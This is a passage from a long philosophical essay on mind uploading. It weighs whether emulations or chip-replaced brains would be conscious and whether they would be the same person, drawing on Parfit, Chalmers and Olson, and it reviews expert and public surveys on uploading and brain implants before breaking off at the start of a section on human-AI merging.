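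Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* separates two forms of biological naturalism that people often treat as one. On the first, biology makes possible some ability that ordinary computers will never match in practice. On the second, a computer could match a person's behaviour and broad abilities but would still lack experience. Fading and dancing qualia are arguments against the second form, while only engineering can show whether the first is true.

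There is some reason to think that a copy need not be perfect. People lose neurons all the time and stay conscious, and the fly model tolerated sizeable errors in its synapses. A chip would have no metabolic waste to clear. It would only have to fire when the neuron would have fired, which a good enough model of the cell's chemistry might predict. Kanai and Ma express the hope that small errors do little harm as a condition:

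difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organization

Here L is a fixed number. If the condition holds, a nearly exact copy has nearly the same experience. Nobody knows whether it holds, how large L would be, or how to measure a difference in experience.

Jaeger's demand for a complete list of functions seems too strict, since a neuron changes enough that it might not match its own list a year later. But he is right that nobody can be sure a model includes everything that matters. A chip that worked for an hour in the laboratory would not be enough, because it would also have to learn and adapt as the neuron would have.

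### Why an emulation's word does not settle it

If you asked an upload whether it was conscious, it would almost certainly say yes. Call this report R. The usual rule for updating beliefs on evidence is

odds after R = odds before R × P(R | conscious) / P(R | not conscious)

An accurate emulation of someone who says they are conscious will say the same, whether or not it has any experience, because it copies the processes that produce the words. The probability of a "yes" is therefore close to 1 in both cases, so someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the emulation was conscious before asking should still think it is about 30% after hearing "yes". A "no" would be surprising, but it would mainly suggest that the copy was inaccurate.

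*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) argues that language models learn to talk about feelings from text written by conscious people, and that readers then fill in the feelings from their own experience. An emulation need not have learned from any text, because the scan copies the brain machinery that produced the person's own reports. An emulation's claim to be conscious is therefore better evidence than a chatbot's that it works as a human brain does, but the claim cannot show that working that way is enough for conscious experience.

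### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), proposed testing whether chips can support consciousness by implanting them in someone whose consciousness is not in doubt. Surgeons would replace a small part of the person's brain that supports conscious experience with a chip, then ask whether anything had changed. If some of the person's experience disappeared, and better chips failed to restore it, the chips' material might be unable to support consciousness. If nothing seemed to change, the material would look promising, though a machine made from it would still need the right organization to be conscious. Moravec's button, which lets a patient switch between tissue and program, is an earlier version of the idea.

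If a chip sends the same signals as the neurons it replaced, the patient must give the same report whatever has happened to the experience, so the report cannot rule out that experience was lost. Chalmers recognised this in 1995 and wrote that there was no point in doing such an experiment, because "we know what the result will be". He still expected the result to convince the person with the chip. If the chip is imperfect, the patient may report that colours have disappeared, but this may only mean that the chip is poorly engineered, since ordinary damage to the visual cortex can have the same effect.

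The test would still help show whether a chip can do a neuron's job. If engineers improved their chips for decades and patients kept losing the same abilities, Seth and Jaeger would look much more convincing.

### What this means for each route

These arguments hardly apply to today's implants, which leave the brain working. The question of consciousness becomes serious only when a device replaces tissue that experience depends on.

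For more radical procedures, much depends on the hardware:

| View | A brain made of neuron-like chips | An emulation on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Conscious, if the chips do the neurons' job | Conscious, if it has the brain's organization in enough detail |
| Kanai and Ma, if consciousness depends on organization | Conscious, if the chips share that organization | Depends on whether the computer's own states carry the organization |
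| IIT | Possibly conscious | At most barely conscious |
| Seth | Doubtful, but more plausible if the chips are lifelike | Very unlikely |
| Bekkers and Ciaunica | Not conscious | Not conscious |

Chalmers's thought experiment compares a series of possible brains and doesn't depend on an operation that turns one into the next. His conclusion therefore applies as much to an upload made by scanning as to gradual replacement, provided the upload has the same organization as the brain. Whether it would be the same person is a separate question. Replacing a brain slowly lets the patient stop if they go blind or lose their memory, but it gives no warning of the loss of consciousness that IIT predicts, because the patient would go on saying that all was well.

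Gradual replacement favours hardware that works at the brain's speed and connects to living cells, which might make it more like a brain. But it doesn't require such hardware, since Moravec's version ends with a program on an ordinary computer, which would not be conscious according to IIT. Replacing brain tissue with young tissue, as Hébert proposes, avoids most of these objections. Seth writes that only a biological neuron could seamlessly replace another.

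Scan-and-copy is the riskiest choice for someone unsure which theory of consciousness is right. It usually destroys a brain that everyone agrees was conscious, and the obvious place to run the copy is an ordinary computer. A cautious customer could ask for the scan to be stored until engineers had built a machine physically wired like a brain. But a running upload moved to such a machine would behave just as before, so its behaviour would not show whether the move had made it conscious.

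## Arguments on whether an upload would be the same person

An upload could be conscious and still not be the person who was scanned. Suppose an upload of a woman called Lena wakes with her memories and character, convinced that it is her. In one case, technicians destroy her brain to make the upload. In another, the scan is harmless, and she goes home while the upload wakes on a computer elsewhere. In a third, instead of scanning her brain, surgeons replace her neurons one at a time over ten years with chips that do the same job, while she carries on with her life.

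"The same person" can mean someone exactly similar or one and the same individual. Parfit (1984) illustrates the difference in *Reasons and Persons* with billiard balls. Two white balls can be exactly alike but are still two balls, while a white ball painted red looks different but is still the same ball. Everyone agrees that the upload is very like Lena, but they disagree about whether she is still alive if only the upload is. Chalmers (2014) points out in *Mind Uploading* that a theory of consciousness can't settle this. A perfect twin would have the same brain organization as you, and so the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival would not keep you alive.

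### What each theory requires

Psychological theories tie survival to memory and character. Parfit starts with direct connections between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still holding a belief. Two people on different days are strongly connected if they share at least half as many connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Hardly anyone is strongly connected to themselves of twenty years ago, so Parfit asks only for a chain. X today is the same person as Y in the past if and only if:

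1. an overlapping chain of strong connections links X to Y (psychological continuity),
2. the chain has the right kind of cause, and
3. the chain has not branched, so nobody else continues Y in the same way.

The "right kind of cause" can be narrow or wide. Parfit describes a climber who hears his companion shout something, then falls and is unconscious for a while. The companion later tells him what the words were, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing them. His apparent memory is accurate, but it comes from the companion's account. On the narrow version, that isn't a real memory, because memories must come about in the normal way, through the person's own brain. The wide version accepts any reliable cause, including a good scan, so only the wide version counts the upload from a fatal scan as Lena. Parfit doubts that the choice matters much. He gives the example of someone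 with artificial eyes, who might not "see" in the strict sense but would have something just as good.

The biological view starts from the fact that we seem to be animals. Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, argues that nobody can send an animal, or any other material thing, as a message by telegraph. Whether a scan kills the animal or leaves it unharmed, "the organism stays behind". If we are brains rather than whole animals, the same argument applies, because the scan doesn't turn the brain into information either.

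Other theories require some process to continue without a break. Under what Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, a person survives only if enough of their brain continues to exist to be the brain of a living person. Khadangi similarly proposes that experience belongs to a single, physically continuing process. In tests on AI models, copied states behaved exactly like the live ones, but Khadangi still counts a process rebuilt from stored data as a new one. This follows from Khadangi's definition, so the tests can't show that the break matters. By that definition, Lena's upload would be a new subject.

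Someone might instead hold that a person survives only if their stream of experience is unbroken. Dreamless sleep is a difficulty for this view, since the stream seems to stop every night. A defender could require only that the brain keep its capacity for experience, but a fatal scan would end that too.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person survives as their closest continuer, meaning whichever later being continues them best, provided it is close enough. An upload made by a fatal scan could therefore be the original person, since no one else continues them, but after a harmless scan the person who was scanned is the closer continuer. On the branching identity view, a mind can split into several descendants with equal claims to be the original. Wiley and Koene (2015) recommend this view in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* and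 refer readers to the work of Michael Cerullo, who defends it.

If the upload is accurate and conscious, the theories imply the following:

| Theory | Fatal scan | Harmless scan | Ten-year replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, any reliable cause, no branching | Lena survives as the upload | Strictly, neither the woman nor the upload is Lena | She survives |
| Same brain (the Physical Criterion, or psychological continuity with its normal cause) | She dies | She lives on in her body | She survives if the chips count as repairs to her brain |
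| Biological view | She dies | She lives on in her body | She survives while her body lives |
| Unbroken stream of experience | She probably dies | She lives on in her body | She survives |
| Closest continuer | She survives as the upload | She lives on in her body | She survives |
| Branching identity | She survives as the upload | She survives as both | She survives |

The strangest entry is in the top row, where a scan ends Lena's existence without injuring her. This result follows from the ban on branching, which philosophers adopted to deal with a serious problem.

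### Two uploads from one scan

Suppose technicians load the data from Lena's fatal scan onto two computers, producing uploads A and B. Olson sets out the trouble roughly like this:

1. If a single upload from this scan would be Lena, then A is Lena and so is B, because both came about in the same way.
2. Identity is transitive. If A is Lena and Lena is B, then A is B.
3. But A is not B. A might have a headache while B enjoys a film.
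4. So A and B can't both be Lena, and since nothing favours one over the other, neither is.
5. Making B did nothing to A. So A would not have been Lena even if B had never existed, and a single upload isn't Lena either.

Under the ban on branching, a single upload would be Lena but two uploads would be two new people, which blocks the argument. Olson finds this arbitrary. A second copy has no effect on the first, so it is hard to see how creating it could end someone's life. He also imagines Martians who can scan brains from a distance. If they copied yours while you were speaking, the ban implies that you would cease to exist in mid-sentence. Someone with your body and false memories of your life would finish the sentence, and nobody would notice.

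If Lena can survive a fatal scan without her body, it is unclear why, after a harmless scan, the continuer with her original body should be Lena rather than the upload. Nozick's theory has a similar weakness, because whether the upload is Lena depends on whether the person with her original body also survives the scan.

Chalmers builds an argument for pessimism about uploading on the harmless scan. He calls the person who keeps the body BioDave and the upload DigiDave:

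1. After a harmless scan, DigiDave is not Dave. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave after a harmless scan, he is not Dave after a fatal one.
3. So a fatal scan kills Dave.

A closest-continuer theorist rejects the second step. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to treat the harmless scan as a split, in which Dave survives as both. He concedes that this raises uncomfortable questions about whether DigiDave has the same rights as BioDave. (A court could decide who owns the flat. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, even discuss identity as a social construction, but a court order would not tell Lena whether to expect to wake up.)

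David Lewis proposed another way to keep the logic consistent: there were two people all along, who shared one body until the scan, like railway lines that share a stretch of track. Parfit replied that this doesn't make identity what matters. The part of their lives they shared before the scan is related to the upload in the way that matters for survival. The upload therefore preserves what matters for both people, including the one whose life doesn't include the upload.

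Or perhaps Lena is a pattern, like a novel, and both uploads are copies of it. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is this kind of abstract object. Mark Walker's *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* also relies on the distinction between a type, such as a novel, and its tokens, the individual copies. Olson has a good objection to the pattern view. Abstract patterns don't change, but Lena does, for example when she falls asleep. A running copy of the pattern can fall asleep, but there are two running copies, so the original problem remains.

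### Parfit's reply that identity is not what matters

Parfit accepts that two uploads can't both be Lena, but thinks this gives her much less reason to worry than it seems to. In his best-known story, a traveller often goes to Mars by a machine that destroys his body on Earth and builds a replica from new matter. One day a new scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart, and he has a few days to live. His replica on Mars, who is expected to live another forty years, promises to look after his children and finish his book. The replica is not him, since each can feel pain that the other doesn't. Yet Parfit argues that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival.

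The main support for the view that identity isn't what matters in survival comes from a thought experiment in which surgeons put each half of your brain into a new body. If only one transplant worked, you would survive, since people do survive with half a brain. If both worked, you couldn't be identical to both patients, but it would be odd to regard two successes as death. So in wanting to survive, you seem to want psychological continuity and connectedness, which can hold between you and two people at once.

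Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, adds a more general argument:

1. Personal identity just consists in other facts, about bodies and psychological links.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter in themselves.
3. So identity doesn't matter in itself.

Parfit imagines that he is partly paralysed and that his twin brother is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft Parfit's head onto his brother's body. Anyone who thinks that a person is a body must say that the patient afterwards would be the brother. Parfit thinks he should accept the operation anyway. Everyone agrees about what would happen to the head and the body, and the only dispute is whether to describe the patient as Parfit or his brother.

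The philosopher Mark Johnston rejects the second step. He argues that if everything consists in facts about particles, and those facts don't matter in themselves, the same reasoning would show that nothing matters. Parfit answers that he means a much closer relation than the one between particles and everything else. Someone who knew all the bodily and psychological links, and understood the word "person", could work out who was who, whereas knowing how every particle moved would not be enough.

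That answers the charge of nihilism. But the argument will not persuade people who think that whether they wake up tomorrow is a further fact, beyond any links between the person today and the person tomorrow. Parfit replies that such a fact would require something like a soul, for which he sees no good evidence.

Olson tests Parfit's conclusion by imagining kidnappers who give you a harmless scan and then torture either the upload or the person with your body, whichever you choose. If the upload has everything that matters, a selfish person should be indifferent. But Olson would much rather they tortured the upload, though he admits that his reaction may be mistaken.

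The test seems to be weaker evidence about fatal scans, which leave no one with your body to prefer. Perhaps an upload has what matters only when it has no closer rival. Olson replies that he knows of no philosopher who has held this view, and that Parfit's own arguments assume that what matters between you and a future person can't depend on who else exists. So anyone who shares Olson's preference must either give up that assumption or accept that a fatal scan doesn't preserve what matters.

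### Whether gradual replacement is safer than a scan

Chalmers also gives an argument for optimism, in which transitivity helps the upload. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months.

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the month before. If replacing 1% could kill him, we could try smaller and smaller pieces, until someone would have to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person.
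2. By transitivity, the person with the wholly artificial brain after 100 months is Dave.
3. The surgeons could do the same in hours, minutes or seconds, and no speed looks like the point at which Dave stops surviving.
4. So Dave also survives if they replace everything at once.

Chalmers thinks a pessimist should resist the last step by saying that the intermediate stages preserve the person's identity. The ship of Theseus survives gradual repairs, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship.

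Wiley and Koene extend the argument to scanning. They argue against the view that a person would survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy, even when both methods produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. They link the two methods through instant replacement, in which chips take over from all the neurons at once.

Scanning and instant replacement both move a person's mental functions, but over different distances. A scan moves them across a room, while replacement in place moves each neuron's function to a chip 10 to 100 micrometres away. Across 86 billion neurons, those small moves add up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. This total is a weak argument for treating the two procedures alike, because no single neuron's function moves further than the width of a hair. A better argument is that any limit on how far the functions could move before the person ceased to survive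 would be arbitrary.

Replacing every neuron in 100 days means replacing 10,000 a second, and even Lena's ten years would require about 270 a second. Wiley and Koene see no rate at which survival could suddenly fail as replacement speeds up from gradual to instant. They find it just as implausible that one of two identical brains could contain more of the original person because its surgeons took longer. If all the neurons can be replaced at once, the order of replacement can't matter either. They conclude that the simplest theory is that scanning and gradual replacement either both preserve the person or both fail to, and they think both preserve the person.

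Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that we already accept such differences in ordinary objects. A tree can replace its cells over the years and remain the same tree, but if all its cells vanished and new ones instantly took their places, it would be a different tree. An identical result is not enough, because a perfect duplicate of Lena with no causal link to her would not be Lena.

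Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's own earlier state produces its later one. The new parts of a slowly changing object have time to settle in and become old parts, so old parts always do most of the causing. In his example, an object has 100 parts and a new part takes three units of time to settle in. At one replacement per unit of time, 97% of the parts at work are old ones. The share falls to 85% at five replacements and 70% at ten. More generally, once the process is under way,

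share of old parts = 1 − settling time / total time

The share over ten years would stay above 99% if a chip took a month to settle into Lena's brain, but would drop to zero if surgeons replaced everything at once.

It isn't clear why a chip that works from its first second should need a month to become part of a brain. If it becomes part of the brain immediately, replacing neurons one by one over an hour is as good as doing it over ten years, so Weber's argument supports avoiding instant replacement more than it supports requiring slow replacement. An upload's first state also depends on Lena's brain, through the scan data. Weber requires the causal path to stay inside a single continuing object, while any reliable path is enough on Parfit's wide version. Wiley and Koene are right that speed can't matter in itself, but they have not shown that the path doesn't matter.

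On the biological view, Lena's survival depends more on her body than on how fast her brain is replaced. Weber notes that the standard version doesn't treat the brain as essential to the organism, so she survives gradual replacement because the rest of her stays alive. By the same reasoning, she could survive instant replacement if the new brain kept her breathing. But if surgeons then moved the chips into a robot, she would stay with her body.

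Gradual replacement is therefore the safer choice for someone unsure about identity, because every theory in the table allows Lena to survive it under at least some conditions. Chalmers also calls it the safest form of uploading. But gradual replacement might be the more dangerous operation. If surgeons worked in 120 monthly sessions, each with a 0.5% risk of death, Lena would have about a 45% chance of dying before they finished. Wiley and Koene deliberately leave such risks out.

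### Missing memories, drifting characters and borrowed recall

Real uploads would have errors, and most of these theories give little guidance on how much error a person can survive. Parfit's rule of one half gives a rough test, though he doesn't claim that the line is exact. Suppose Lena normally has 1,000 direct connections to herself the day before. An upload with 700 of them would be strongly connected to her and count as Lena, but one with 400 would not. Losing only memories might not be fatal, because intentions, beliefs and character also count. On Parfit's account, a person can survive complete amnesia.

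The test gives odd results when copying errors accumulate. If technicians copy the upload, then copy the copy, and each transfer keeps 70% of the connections, the third version has only 34% of Lena's. Yet each version is strongly connected to the one before, so by the chain rule the third is still Lena. This is a good reason to consider the number of direct connections as well as the chain.

Parfit imagines a range of possible operations, each replacing more of his cells than the one before, with cells less like his own. At the far end, the patient is a replica of Greta Garbo and clearly not Parfit, but no one could find the exact operation that turned him into someone else. He concludes that in the middle of the range, the question "Would that be me?" has no answer, even though we could know everything about what would happen.

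An upload with slightly wrong learning rules would drift from the original over time. Suppose an ordinary person loses half of their direct connections every 20 years, while the upload loses half every two years. After ten years the person has 71% left and the upload has 3%, even though each day of the upload's life was strongly connected to the day before. The wide version still counts the upload as Lena. The narrow version may not, because Parfit says continuity of character fails if tampering with the brain causes radical and unwanted changes. People also change a great deal in ordinary life, but they usually have some control over how.

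Now suppose Lena keeps her brain but relies on an AI implant to record her days, so that her own neurons store only a tenth of her new memories. When she wants to recall a dinner, the AI supplies the details. On the narrow version, she is like the climber, who has an accurate account of something he once heard but no memory of it. On the wide version, she remembers the dinner, as long as the AI is reliable and doesn't embellish. If the implant failed after a year, Lena would lose most of that year but keep her older memories and her character, so she would have survived with amnesia. If it failed after forty years, the loss would be much worse, but on the biological view she would still be the same person.

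### Choosing when the theories disagree

Suppose Lena must decide about a fatal scan. One way is to estimate the chance that everything needed for her survival holds:

s = P(the upload works) × P(it is conscious) × P(it is her)

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The last is her confidence in the theories that count a fatal scan as survival. With purely illustrative values of 50%, 50% and 40%, s is 10%. If U is the number of years the upload would live and L the number she has left without it, the scan offers her more expected years of life when

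s × U > L

For U = 200, the scan is worth 20 expected years, so Lena should refuse it if she is healthy with 40 years ahead and accept it if she has a month to live. But if U were 1,000, the formula would imply that even the healthy Lena should accept a 90% chance of losing everything. Most people would surely refuse that gamble, and refusing is reasonable if extra centuries are worth less to them than the decades they can expect.

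A healthy person can also wait for better technology, but waiting will not settle the question of identity, because any accurate upload will believe that it is the original, and as Parfit notes, so would a mere replica. If he is right that nothing is left to discover once we know all the other facts, Lena's 40% is closer to a measure of how much she should care about the upload's future as her own, since there is no hidden fact for her to be uncertain about.

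Chalmers leans towards the view that an upload would be the same person. He would hesitate before a scan that killed him, but would be happy to upload gradually. If harmless scans become possible, a healthy person could keep one on file in case of an accident. An upload made from it would have no memory of anything after the scan, but the person would have given up very little by being scanned.

Someone near death also has a lot to lose by refusing. In his essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, Kenneth Hayworth imagines grandchildren who conclude that our generation died because it could not accept that people are physical machines. He is right that a doubtful chance of survival may be far better than none. But accepting that we are physical doesn't settle whether uploading works, since Olson thinks we are entirely physical and rejects uploading for that reason.

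Even a dying patient has something to lose by choosing to be uploaded. Good preservation may have to begin before her heart stops, so she would lose her last days or weeks with her family. If the upload turns out to be someone else, she will also have created a person who may suffer from faults in the copy.

She would also have to choose a preservation method before anyone knows which theory is right. Chemical fixation preserves the wiring better, so it suits someone who expects to survive as an upload. Only cryonic storage without fixation leaves open the remote possibility that doctors will one day revive the brain itself, which Chalmers compares to waking from a long coma. A patient who shares Olson's view would have little reason to pay for any other method.

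## Surveys of experts and the public on uploading and implants

Lena's decision depended on how much confidence to place in each theory, so she might want to know what the people who study these questions think. Researchers have surveyed philosophers, neuroscientists, doctors, people who work in brain preservation, and the general public. They asked each group slightly different questions, so the percentages are harder to compare than they look.

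### Philosophers on survival

In 2020 the organizers of the PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to answer questions from across philosophy, and 1,785 did. One question, as worded in PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Of the about 1,000 people who answered it, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards "death", 27.5% chose "survival", and 18.4% gave another answer.

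It is surprising that so many chose death, because psychological theories of identity, which are the most favourable to uploading, were the most popular in the same survey (43.7%, against 19.1% for the biological view). The philosophers were more evenly divided about a teletransporter like the one in Parfit's story, with 40.1% choosing death and 35.2% survival. The traveller arrives with a living brain, so that question is almost purely about identity. An upload would also have to be conscious, and only a third of respondents were functionalists about consciousness. Doubts about whether an upload would be conscious may therefore explain much of the difference between the two death figures.

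The question doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual or all at once, or whether the emulation is conscious. A philosopher who would accept ten years of gradual replacement but refuse a fatal scan would have had to write in an answer. Most of those who answered it had also chosen to answer more than their compulsory questions, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

### Neuroscientists and physicians on preserved brains

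For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024. They recruited 33 from researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory, and the rest from a computational neuroscience conference. Respondents estimated the chance that a hypothetical animal brain, successfully preserved with chemical fixation and cold storage, would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories".

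The median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Respondents seemed unaware of this split, since they tended to expect their colleagues to answer as they did.

The median estimate was a 40% chance that someone could in theory use a preserved brain to build an emulation with the original animal's memories. The estimate rose to 62% if researchers had recorded the activity of the animal's brain cells before preservation.

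Most respondents (70.5%) thought that long-term memories consist mainly of connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, but only 45.6% agreed that a complete static snapshot of a brain would be enough to read out even one specific memory. Many thought that researchers would also need to measure changing brain activity.

The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a human emulation would exist by about 2125, much later than Schons's optimistic date in the late 2040s. The date is approximate because the answer options jumped from 2095 to 2125. Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group responded, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so views on uploading probably did not influence who took part.

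A year later, in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) put a similar question to 334 US physicians on a website for verified health professionals. In the scenario, an elderly patient suffers a cardiac arrest and is preserved within minutes, and biopsies show intact brain structure down to the synapses. The physicians' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information behind memory and personality, so that revival might one day be possible. Asked simply how plausible it was that preservation could allow some form of revival, 27.9% called it plausible and 47% implausible.

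The 25.5% estimate assumes very good preservation. If only half of real cases reached that standard, and the rest had no chance, the average patient's chance would fall to about 13%. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that 25.5% is close to the 22% of people resuscitated outside hospital who survive to admission. The comparison is weak because the 22% comes from counting actual survivors, whereas nobody has revived a preserved patient.

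Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons are weirdly optimistic about cryonics for life extension, survey finds* reports a median of 72% among neurosurgeons. According to the paper itself, medians ranged from roughly 20% to 30% across specialties, and the groups were too small for reliable comparisons.

The physicians' views on what should be allowed may be more useful than their probability estimates. Of those surveyed, 70.7% thought doctors should be allowed to give a dying patient an anti-clotting drug purely to improve preservation. For patients who had chosen assisted dying, 44.3% would let preservation start after the patient lost consciousness but before the heart stopped, and 28.8% would not.

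This time the invitation named the topic, which may have attracted doctors interested in it. The researchers also have a stake in the answers. Kendziorra runs a company that offers preservation, McKenzie works for a non-profit that preserves brains, and Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book arguing that we should abolish death.

### People who preserve brains for a living

Biostasis is the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, invited 46 people who work in the field to complete a questionnaire, and 22 did. One question was what they thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done as well as possible. Anyone not interested in being preserved could answer as if they were someone they knew who had signed up.

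Sixteen of the 22 (73%) at least leaned towards the view that emulation would be genuine revival with continuity of experience. Five (23%) leaned against this view or firmly rejected it, and one was unsure. On average, they gave emulation a 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive people preserved by 2025.

With so few respondents, one person changing their mind would move the result by 4.5 percentage points. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be optimists, and several of them work for organizations that preserve people or plan to. They also cite a survey of cryonicists, people already drawn to preservation, in which only about half thought that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

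### Forecasts of digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* reports a survey of 67 experts, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds, conducted in February and March 2025. The survey asked about consciousness but not personal identity. It defined a digital mind as any computer system with subjective experience and roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more, whether or not it is a copy of a person. The median estimates were a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50% chance that one will exist by 2050.

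They expected the likeliest candidates for consciousness to arrive late:

| Type of system | Could be conscious in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation, including emulations | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning system, such as a chatbot | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as brain-like or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind is ever created | – | 20% |

These are medians, so the last column need not add up to 100%.

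The organizers recruited partly through research groups that study digital minds, and they warn that the sample probably contains too many people who take the idea seriously. The breakdown by expertise supports that warning. Specialists gave a median estimate of 50.5% for the chance of a digital mind by 2040, while the professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven, gave 15%. However, *Futures with Digital Minds* cites a larger survey in which AI researchers and the US public both gave conscious AI a 50% chance of existing by 2050.

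### Who condemns uploading

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies of moral reactions to mind uploading, with 952 people in total. Participants read a story, based on Moravec's procedure, about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy each to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" on a scale from 1 to 7.

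In the first study, of 268 Americans recruited online, people who cared more about moral purity disapproved more. Each extra point on a seven-point purity scale went with a quarter of a point more disapproval. Religious people also disapproved more, and science fiction fans less. Together these three traits explained only about a fifth of the variation in answers.

In the next study, 160 visitors to a public library in Finland each read one of four versions of the story, in which the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. The destination made no detectable difference, but with about 40 people per version, the study could have missed a small one. Religion no longer had an independent effect, but purity and science fiction still did.

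Later studies also found that people more prone to sexual disgust tended to disapprove of uploading, while people more afraid of death tended to approve of it. Whether the scientist's body died made no difference to approval, even though philosophers argue a lot about fatal and harmless scans. People who condemned suicide were, if anything, more accepting of uploading, which would make sense if they saw it as a way to escape death.

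Laakasuo told PsyPost that his group had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust but could not explain it. The link with science fiction is easier to understand. The stories may make uploading seem normal, or people who already like such ideas may seek the stories out.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) describes a study in which 1,007 people read much the same story. Average approval was 4.58 out of 7 among those who believed that death is the end, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so those who believed in an afterlife were close to neutral on average. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less, but that feeling accounted for under 4% of the variation in approval.

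### Implants for treatment and for enhancement

Polls on brain implants show a much sharper divide, which depends on the implant's purpose. The Pew Research Center surveyed just over 10,000 American adults in November 2021. About 56% thought widespread use of brain chips to process information faster would be a bad idea for society, and 13% thought it would be a good idea. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) also reports that few people wanted such a chip themselves. But 77% supported implants for medical purposes such as helping paralysed people move, according to Gizmodo.

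Some of the resistance is to the device rather than to enhancement itself. Around 60% said they would be more comfortable with an enhancing chip if they could turn its effects on and off, and 53% if it required no surgery, which is encouraging for companies such as Merge Labs. Fortune (2022) reports that 83% wanted tougher testing for brain chips than for existing medical devices. This caution is not specific to brain chips, since 87% also wanted tougher testing for driverless cars than for ordinary ones.

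These answers date from before Neuralink implanted its device in anyone. Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains* (2024), published days after Arbaugh's operation, still relied on the 2021 poll. The poll also covered chips in general, not joining one's mind to an AI, which might well be less popular.

### Facts, identity and values

The experts' disagreements about facts are fairly modest. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners a question from the survey of neuroscientists, and 81% agreed that memories are stored mainly in connections and synaptic strengths, compared with 70.5% of neuroscientists. Practitioners were more optimistic about emulating a preserved brain, but experiments could narrow that gap. For example, if someone read a learned route through a maze from a preserved mouse brain, the neuroscientists who put the chance of emulation at 10% would have to reconsider.

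The gap on survival is much wider, with 73% of practitioners and 27.5% of philosophers holding that a person would survive uploading. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since the practitioners had to imagine the best possible emulation, and some from different views about consciousness. But much of it probably comes from different views about identity, and reading a mouse's memories would not change those. People who thought an upload would be someone else also had less reason to work in biostasis.

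Values matter most in the public's answers. In Laakasuo's story, the scientist wakes up in the computer, so participants who wanted to punish him did not necessarily doubt that he had survived. The divide over implants is also partly about values, though a paralysed person has more to gain from the same operation. Not everyone wants a longer life, either. In the PhilPapers Survey, 44.9% of philosophers said they would choose immortality and 41.3% said they would not.

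### Why a majority cannot show that people survive

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority can be far more reliable than any of its members if they vote independently and each has the same chance of being right. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, it will be right less than 0.1% of the time. A vote is therefore good evidence only if we have reason to think the voters do better than chance.

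Nobody can check whether philosophers are right about survival the way we can check a weather forecast, by waiting to see if it rains. Philosophers also don't judge independently, since they learn from the same few thought experiments. And if Parfit is right that there is no further fact to discover, the vote is partly about how to use the word "survive". These problems apply equally to the 54.2% who chose death.

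Polling uploads would not help, because they would mostly share the opinions of the people who had chosen to be scanned. One of McKenzie's respondents said that a sceptic's emulation might be distressed to learn that it was an emulation.

Expert opinion is still worth considering, because philosophers know the arguments and have looked for mistakes in them. If nearly all of them agreed, Lena should take their view seriously. But they don't, so a company could not honestly tell her that experts regard uploading as survival, and a government could not ban it on the grounds that experts agree it is killing.

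A better survey would separate the questions that "survival or death?" combines. Researchers could describe Lena's fatal scan, her harmless scan and her ten-year replacement, and tell half the respondents that the result is certainly conscious. They could then ask whether she survives, whether she has as much reason to care about the result as about her own future, and whether the procedure should be legal. Comparing the two halves would show how much doubts about consciousness contribute to answers of "death". The second question would identify respondents who agree with Parfit that Lena could have what matters without surviving.

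## Whether a human joined to an AI would be one agent, and of what kind

An upload of Lena would be a single agent, as she was, even if it turned out to be a different person. If she instead kept her brain and linked it to an AI, the result might be one agent or two. Altman's case for merging depends on which it is, because he hopes merging will put everyone on one team, and two linked agents can still want different things.

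### Four signs of a single agent

An agent is something that pursues goals by acting on what it knows. There is no agreed test for where one agent stops and the next begins, but in an ordinary person four things go together:

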